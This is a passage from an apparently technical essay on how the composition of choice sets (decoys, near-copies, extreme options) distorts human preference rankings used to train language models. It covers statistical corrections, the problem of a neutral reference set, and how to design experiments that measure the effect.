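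Drawing several samples from one model can do this, even though each sample is independent of the others. Suppose a model writes short answers 80% of the time and full ones 20% of the time, and a set of four contains a short answer A, a full answer B and two more samples. Assume that A and B are good enough that half the other answers of each kind are clearly weaker, and that the rest are too similar in quality to have an effect. Each extra sample then has a 40% chance of being a weaker short answer and a 10% chance of being a weaker full one. Of the weaker answers, 56% of sets contain only short ones, 11% contain only full ones, and 8% contain both. If the effects cancel in that last group, A ranks above B 53.6% of the time, and the odds that the trained model produces A rather than B rise about fourfold.

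The effect could build up if developers collect new rankings from the trained model. Short answers would make up 94% of its output, so more sets would contain weaker short answers, and the shift would grow from 3.6 points to 5.3. If raters instead show a repulsion effect, in which a weak answer hurts the one it resembles, the process would correct itself, because the first round would cut short answers to about half of the output and later sets would be balanced.

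Dumbalska and colleagues found that a clearly better option lowers people's preference for the one it beats. An average short answer will have about as many stronger companions as weaker ones, so their opposing effects could cancel. The best short answers have mostly weaker companions, so the error is likely to be largest for the answers that training is meant to encourage.

Mixing strong and weak models, as Xu and colleagues did, carries a similar risk if the models' styles differ. If the weaker model is terse and makes more mistakes, the response set will contain many weaker versions of short answers but few weaker versions of full ones. Asking for varied responses, as the Community Alignment team did, should reduce the number of weaker versions of any one answer, but it may add extreme responses.

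### Changing which responses raters see

A developer can balance the sets by including a weaker B as often as a weaker A, but this fully corrects the shift only if the two have equally strong effects. If a weaker A moves raters by 8 points but a weaker B moves them by only 4, and each appears in 35% of sets, raters still rank A above B 51.4% of the time. A's odds in the trained model then rise by about 75%.

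The developer could correct rankings already collected by giving more weight to the rarer kind of set. In the worked example, counting each set with a weaker B six times would restore the 50% figure, but the estimate would be about as noisy as one based on half as many rankings. Someone would also have to decide which responses count as weaker versions of which others. If every set contains a weaker A, no weighting can correct the shift.

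*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) applies a related method to a different problem, which is that people with different tastes often see different options. In its example, a quarter of people prefer cats and the rest prefer dogs. Cat people usually choose between a cat and a dog, while dog people usually have a fish as a third option. Nobody's preference depends on the fish, but dogs get 50% of choices without it and 70% with it, so it seems to make dogs more attractive. If everyone saw both sets equally often, dogs would get 62.5% of choices in each.

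The same problem could arise in chatbot conversations. In PRISM, later replies came from each participant's favourite model, so someone who liked long answers may have kept seeing pairs of long answers. A researcher comparing these pairs with other people's could mistake the participant's preference for a context effect.

Tomlinson and colleagues weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that this person would see this set. They assume that researchers know every relevant characteristic that determined the set, and that every set had some chance of appearing. In data on Expedia hotel searches, weighting reduced the estimated aversion to high prices. It also reduced the apparent context effects of price, but did not eliminate them. The team had to estimate the probabilities for Expedia. A developer who generates the choice sets can record or control those probabilities, or avoid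 the problem by assigning sets to raters at random.

Removing near-duplicates before raters see them reduces vote splitting in best-of-K choice. It may also remove some decoys, but it can miss a rambling, weaker version of a good answer if the two share little wording. The weighting method of Procaccia and colleagues works on comparisons that raters have already made, so it can't undo a change in their judgment. For datasets in which each response appears only once, Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option, but they leave this approach for future work.

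### Changing the statistical model

If raters have fixed values, breaking each full ranking into all its pairs corrects the error that vote splitting caused under Luce's rule in the three-loss comparison. It doesn't help in the worked example, because the 54% there is already a pairwise frequency. It also can't correct best-of-K data, because a best-of-K choice leaves the rejected responses unranked.

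Economists have several models that relax IIA. In a *nested logit*, the analyst has to sort similar options into groups, so that "feline" takes more choices from "cat" than from "dog". In a *mixed logit*, people differ in how much they care about each attribute, such as price or quality. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies this model to preference tuning, explains that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model under mild conditions.

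As Tomlinson and colleagues point out, adding an option to a mixed logit can never raise another option's share of first choices, so the model can't represent the attraction effect. A mixed logit also satisfies pairwise invariance in full rankings, so it would treat the 54% in the worked example as a real preference. The same is true of the correlated model that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied. These models can correct for similarity between responses, but not for a change in how raters judge the responses.

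Some models allow each item to change the appeal of the others. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, built one for rankings. Each ordered pair of items has a number, u, for how much the second item's presence helps or hurts the first. An item's score is the sum of the effects of the other items in the set:

score of A among A, B and C = u(A, B) + u(A, C)

Luce's rule, with e^score as the weight, gives the chance that A comes first. The rater then chooses again among the remaining responses, as in the Plackett–Luce model, but with new scores. If the weaker version never came first, an effect of 0.32 on A and zero on B would reproduce the 58% in the worked example.

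This model usually predicted new rankings better than the Plackett–Luce model:

| Data | Average loss, Plackett–Luce | Average loss, items influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Votes in Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| PREF-SOC, a collection of datasets | 5.52 | 5.54 |

On the sushi data, the loss fell by 0.77, which means that the new model typically gave the actual ranking about twice the probability that the other model did. On the election data, the two models predicted a voter's first choice about equally well, and the gain came mainly from the next few places.

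A better fit doesn't prove that the items influenced anyone. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many Irish voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Fixed political loyalties would produce that pattern. Tomlinson and colleagues also show that the same formula can arise if people's choice sets are merely correlated with their tastes. When a model of this kind was fitted to data on how San Francisco residents travelled, it showed significant context effects, but these were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the travellers' characteristics. The compilers of the data had counted driving as an option only for people with a licence and a car, so the choice sets already depended on those characteristics.

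The model is also hard to fit to chatbot responses because it has 12 effects to estimate for four responses, compared with three free weights in the Plackett–Luce model, and most responses appear in only one set. And it assumes that a response stops influencing the rater once the rater has ranked it, even though the response usually stays on the screen.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effects from each item's features, so it doesn't need repeated items. Its neural network splits an item's score into an intrinsic part and the effects of the other items in the set, taken singly, in pairs, and in larger groups. A decoy raises the score of the option it resembles, while a near-copy lowers the score of the option it duplicates. The compromise effect needs two other items, because an option is in the middle only if others lie on both sides. Users can limit how many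 other items the network considers together. The model could in principle learn how a rambling answer affects a good long one, but it would need training data in which similar responses appear in different kinds of set.

### Which choice set is neutral?

Even a perfect model of context effects gives response A a different score in each choice set, while a language model usually trains on one score per response. If any response can affect any other, raters' choices don't determine the intrinsic part of A's score, the part that doesn't depend on the other responses, which would be the obvious one to use. Suppose a developer adds 5 to A's intrinsic score and 5 to A's effect on every other response. In sets with A, all the scores rise by 5, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Scores in sets without A don't change. The same judgments therefore fit any intrinsic scores.

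Someone has to decide which choice set counts as neutral. In the worked example, the decision changes the result greatly:

| Choice set treated as neutral | A ranks above B | Score gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by, with β at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| With a weaker A | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| With a weaker B | 42% | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| The developer's own mix | 54% | 0.16 | 5 |

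Pairwise preferences can form cycles, and the scores then depend on which pairs the developer includes. This is a drawback of using A and B alone, which otherwise seems natural. Procaccia and colleagues show that their weighting, a second option, approximates the scores a developer would get by comparing every possible response, with all parts of the space of responses counting equally. This protects against duplicates but gives weight to strange responses that no model would write. A third option is to average over the responses that the current model produces, but then the neutral set changes as the model trains. Users often see just one answer, so none of these sets matches their situation exactly.

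Developers make this choice even when they use an ordinary reward model, because training one on the worked example amounts to treating their own mix of responses as neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a score fitted to many people's comparisons as a summary that depends on the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function, rather than as a neutral human preference.

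Some training methods let the reward depend on which responses are compared. In one method that *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes, an AI judge ranks a group of responses from the model being trained. The best gets a reward of 1, the worst gets −1, and the others are evenly spaced between them. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains a reward model to read a whole list and output its order, and argues that seeing the alternatives makes the ranking more reliable than sorting separate scores. Comparing responses may help the judge notice mistakes. But whatever the model happens to write now serves as the neutral set, and the judge may have context effects too.

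*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two ways to turn an AI judge's pairwise comparisons into one reward per response. The judge can compare each response with all the others from the same prompt, and the developer then averages the results. Or the judge can compare all the other responses with a single one, called the pivot. This gives them the same reference point, but a different pivot could change their order.

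Separate scores avoid this dependence during training. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, prefers them because pairwise verdicts can change when the two outputs swap places, which gives the model contradictory feedback. Separate scoring also requires fewer evaluations. Eight outputs take eight evaluations to score separately, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. The paper still uses pairwise preferences to train its reward model, so any context effects in those preferences could carry over into the separate scores.

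### Training raters to fit the model

Developers could also try to change how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two routes taken by a vehicle that gained or lost points as it moved across a grid. The researchers wanted some participants to prefer the route with more points, and others to prefer the route closer to the best possible play. The two rules can favor different routes, because a route may collect few points while heading straight for a large prize.

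Showing people the relevant totals made their choices fit either rule better. Teaching them to work out the totals themselves also improved the fit, in an experiment with ten people in each group. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

Closer agreement with a rule didn't always produce better programs. Programs that learned from people trained to follow the best-play rule performed well more often than those that learned from untrained people, but programs that learned from people trained to count points did comparatively poorly. When the researchers taught people the rules in one game and tested them in another, only the points rule carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both a difficult rule and a new game tired people out.

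Participants always compared two routes, so the study doesn't show whether training can make raters ignore a third response. The researchers also knew how many points each route was worth, so they could check whether people had followed the rule. There is no known correct answer for how much brevity should count against completeness. Warning AI recruiters about the attraction effect didn't remove it in Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment, and a warning might not help people much more. Raters could learn to rank by a simple rule, such as counting errors, and become less sensitive to the choice set, but their rankings would then leave out other things they value in an answer.

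## How could the effect be measured?

Researchers could measure the effect by showing people the same two responses, A and B, in several choice sets and counting how often A ranks above B in each. The main difficulty is ruling out other reasons for a difference between sets.

### Building the choice sets

Researchers would start with a few hundred prompts and two good responses to each, such as the short answer A and the full-page answer B about the wine stain. A shift matters most when raters find the two responses close, so a first group of raters would judge each pair with no other responses shown. The researchers would keep the pairs in which 40 to 60% of raters prefer A.

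A small pilot meant to find closely matched pairs will also select some lopsided ones by chance. With 20 raters per pair, a response that 70% of raters would prefer has a 23% chance of getting between 40 and 60% of the pilot votes. Because the pilot's figures make the chosen pairs look closer than they are, the main experiment needs fresh judgments of each pair shown alone.

The researchers would then prepare five more responses to each prompt, which gives six kinds of choice set:

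| Shown with A and B | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | The starting point |
| A weaker A | A short answer that leaves out a step | Whether a decoy helps the short answer |
| A weaker B | The rambling answer C | Whether a decoy helps the full answer |
| A useless response | The hot-iron answer D | Whether an answer worse than both changes their order |
| An extreme response | Five pages covering every fabric | Whether raters move towards the middle option |
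| A near-copy | A in different words | Whether duplicates do more than split first places |

The weaker versions need checking, since raters may not agree that they are worse. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, avoided this problem in a study of AI judges. They used prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, and generated responses that broke one, two or all three. A human study could include some such prompts. For the other prompts, pilot raters should nearly always rank A above its weaker version, and a fair share should still rank that version above B.

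In the main experiment, a computer picks one of the six sets at random for each prompt a rater sees. It shows the responses in random order, and the rater ranks all of them. No rater sees the same prompt twice, because a rater who remembers putting A above B may repeat that ranking.

Like Rajput and colleagues, the researchers should fix their materials and analysis before they start. The plan should include a rule for excluding careless raters. In the rectangle experiment on the attraction effect, Trueblood and colleagues included 180 trials in which one rectangle was clearly the largest, and dropped four students who did unusually badly on them. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* instead set a threshold of 80% correct in advance. Exclusions should depend only on check tasks like these. If researchers also dropped raters for odd rankings in the main task, and larger sets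 produced more odd rankings, the groups would no longer be comparable.

### What to count

A's share of first places is a poor measure, because it tends to fall when researchers add a response that any rater might like best. Psychologists often use A's share of the first places that go to either A or B, but this can also change when no rater changes their preference between A and B. In the pet example, adding "feline" cuts the relative share of "cat" against "dog" from 50% to 33%, yet half of the full rankings would still put "cat" above "dog".

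The outcome should therefore be

share = rankings with A above B / all rankings

and the effect of a third response is the difference between this share with the response present and the share for the pair alone. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, pairwise invariance fails.

Raters with fixed values cannot cause such a difference, however much they disagree with one another. But Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues show in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that the first choices of such raters can still produce similarity and compromise effects. Finding those effects in best-of-K data therefore would not prove that any rater's judgment had changed.

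The main comparison should be between the set that adds a weaker version of A and the set that adds a weaker version of B. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, point out that when both sets have three options, the number of options cannot explain a difference between them. If each weaker version helps the response it resembles, the two sets shift preferences in opposite directions, which makes the effect easier to detect. Comparing each set with the pair alone then shows how much each contributed to the difference, which Eickhoff's experiment on search results could not show.

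This comparison also provides a strict test for studies that record only the best response. If raters are stable, adding a response cannot raise A's or B's share of first places above its share in the pair. The two shares in the pair add up to 100%, so A's share beside its own decoy and B's share beside its own decoy can average at most 50%. In Trueblood and colleagues' experiment, the wide rectangle got 56% beside its strongest decoy and the tall one got 51% beside its own, an average of 53.5%. An average below 50% would not have shown that the students were stable, because a decoy that takes some first places can hide a real shift.

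### How many judgments?

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of judgments needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of raters who put A above B in the two conditions. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power. For a move from 50% to 55%,

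n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 = 1,560

n is about 605 for a move from 50% to 58%. The last column below assumes that a weaker A and a weaker B have equal and opposite effects.

| Shift caused by each added response | Judgments per condition, against the pair alone | Judgments per condition, weaker A against weaker B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,350 | 1,085 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 390 |
| 8 points | 605 | 150 |

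Six conditions with 1,560 judgments each require 9,360 judgments in total. Each of the five comparisons between a set and the pair could also produce a false positive by chance. Testing each at the 1% level corrects for this, but raises the number of judgments needed per condition to about 2,320.

Earlier experiments suggest planning for a small shift. Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five studies of the attraction effect that used shapes, crime suspects or consumer products. Their central estimates of the shift ranged from about 2 to 13 points, and the shift in Dumbalska and colleagues' house rankings was 3 to 5 points.

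These numbers are for independent judgments of A against B. A ranking of A, B and C yields three pairs, so 520 rankings yield 1,560 pairs, but only 520 compare A with B. The other two pairs in each ranking come from the same reading by the same person, so they may repeat the same mistakes. With 520 rankings per condition, the chance of detecting a move from 50% to 55% is about 37%, not 80%.

Several rankings by one rater are not fully independent either. If each rater made 20 judgments in only one condition, and any two of those judgments had a correlation of 0.05, the study would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many judgments as if they were independent. Giving every rater a mix of conditions removes much of this problem, because someone who always likes short answers then adds to A's share in all six conditions. The analysis should still allow for differences between raters and between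 prompts. Collecting all the judgments on one prompt would show the effect only for that prompt.

Testing a few chosen sets keeps the task manageable. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, recount that Luce estimated that comparing choices from two and three options would take thousands of judgments. They prove that the number of judgments needed to detect any violation of IIA, in any choice set, grows exponentially with the number of items. Their lower bound on that number depends on the combined size of the sets tested, which is 17 for the six sets here and 441 for all the sets of two or more that the same seven responses could form.

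### What else could move the rankings?

Raters may skim when they have more to read. Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer A, and that 10% of raters guess when they see two responses but 30% guess when they see three. A then ranks above B 59% of the time in pairs and 57% in sets of three, although no one's preference has changed. Random guessing moves every share towards 50%, so it cannot shift an evenly split pair. Researchers can estimate how many raters guess by including check tasks with an obvious correct order. A rater who guesses the order of three responses is right one time in six, so if 80% of raters get the obvious order right, about 24% are guessing.

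Tired raters might also start to favour short answers, which would raise A's share in every larger set. This could distort even the main comparison, because adding a weaker B gives raters another full page to read, while adding a weaker A gives them only a few more sentences. To test for this, researchers could have some raters read an unrelated passage of the same length as the weaker B before ranking A and B alone. If A gains as much from the passage as from the weaker B, the extra reading is the likely cause. Researchers should also vary when each kind of set appears in a session, and include pairs in which A and B are equally long but differ in something else, such as tone.

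A third response can also teach raters what a good answer looks like. Someone who knows nothing about wine stains might learn from B's weaker version that a step can be left out, and then check A for it. *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items* reports that products people could see but not choose still affected how they valued the available ones, and attributes this to prior expectations. To separate learning from comparison, researchers could give some raters a list of the correct steps and a written standard before they see any responses. They could show others the third response on an earlier page and remove it before the ranking. If the shift in rankings disappears when raters have the list, it probably came from learning, and if it appears only while all three responses are on the screen, it probably came from direct comparison. Memory makes the two harder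 to separate, since raters can still compare A with a response they have just read.

Learning of this kind breaks pairwise invariance, but it may also make judgments more accurate, in which case a developer would want to keep the effect. A reward model would learn the shift either way. Comparing the raters' choices with expert judgments of A and B would show whether the third response moved raters towards the better answer or away from it.

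Forced rankings create another difficulty when raters see no real difference between A and B. If the third response is a weaker version of A, a rater might put A first only because A is visibly better than that version, while B has no similar comparison in its favor. The researchers could let half the raters declare ties and count each tie as half a win for A. If adding the third response shifts the results only among raters who have to choose, it is mainly affecting how they break ties.

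Giving raters the option of a tie may not be enough. Tripathi and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. When the judges scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score 85 to 93% of the time, but when they compared the two directly, they called only 2 to 7% of the pairs ties. Human raters may differ, but it would be sensible to also ask them how strongly they prefer A or B.

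### Reanalysing existing rankings

Existing data can provide a cheaper but rougher test if the same two responses appear in different sets and the individual rankings were saved. WMT's published rankings of randomly drawn translations are good candidates for comparing results with and without the human translation in the set.

A single pair of systems would provide little evidence. CU-Bojar and CU-Tecto were compared in 81 rankings. If the human translation was present in a quarter of them, a researcher would be comparing about 20 rankings with 61, and the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points. Pooling many pairs would help, but the researcher would first have to predict which system in each pair would do worse when the human translation was present, because otherwise shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

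Pooling can also create an effect where none exists. In an example from Katsimpokis and colleagues, the option that should benefit is chosen 30 times out of 50 in one set and 10 times out of 25 in another. Its shares of 60% and 40% average to 50%, so there is no context effect, but pooling the raw counts gives 40 out of 75, or 53%. When Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalyzed 15 effects with equal weight for each set, the conclusion changed for four of them.

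Measuring the effect in the Community Alignment dataset would require new judgments, because everyone who judged a prompt apparently saw the same four responses. Researchers could show similar raters only two of the four. If a response won a larger share of choices among all four responses than between the two, stable preferences could not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues guarantee only ten judgments for each shared set, which leaves a margin of error of about 31 percentage points on a share near 50%, so this test would also have to pool many prompts.

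Statisticians have published a test of IIA for full rankings that does not require different choice sets. Mollica and Tardella (2020), in *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models*, go through each ranking one place at a time. At each place, they take the items still unranked and count how often each one finishes above each of the others. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A's chance of finishing above B should be the same at every place where both remain. Their statistic adds up the departures from this rule:

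X² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

They then compare the total with totals from 1,000 datasets simulated from the fitted model. In their simulations, which used 300 to 600 rankings of the same items, the test rejected a correct model less than 5% of the time. Most language-model datasets have far fewer rankings of any one set of responses.

The test can also show a clear violation of IIA when every rater has fixed preferences. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters prefer short answers and 40 prefer full ones. If they are shown A, B and another full answer, E, then A ranks above B in 60% of all the rankings, but in none of the 20 that put E first.

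Testing whether rankings fit the Plackett–Luce model can miss a real context effect. If showing response C makes every rater like response A more, the rankings can still fit the model perfectly, with a higher weight for A.

Older tests of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) compare different sets by fitting a model with and without one of the options and checking whether the estimates change. Seshadri and Ugander report that, in simulations, these tests often rejected IIA in data generated to satisfy it, even with very large samples.

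No statistical test can make up for choice sets that depend on the people who saw them. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if people with different tastes see different sets, their combined choices can follow any pattern, even if each person satisfies IIA. This dependence can be hard to spot. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) describes a dataset on car choices that seemed to show strong context effects. According to the original description of the data, which the paper cites, the survey's designers had built each choice set to match the respondent's preferences. An influential earlier paper using the data had not mentioned this.
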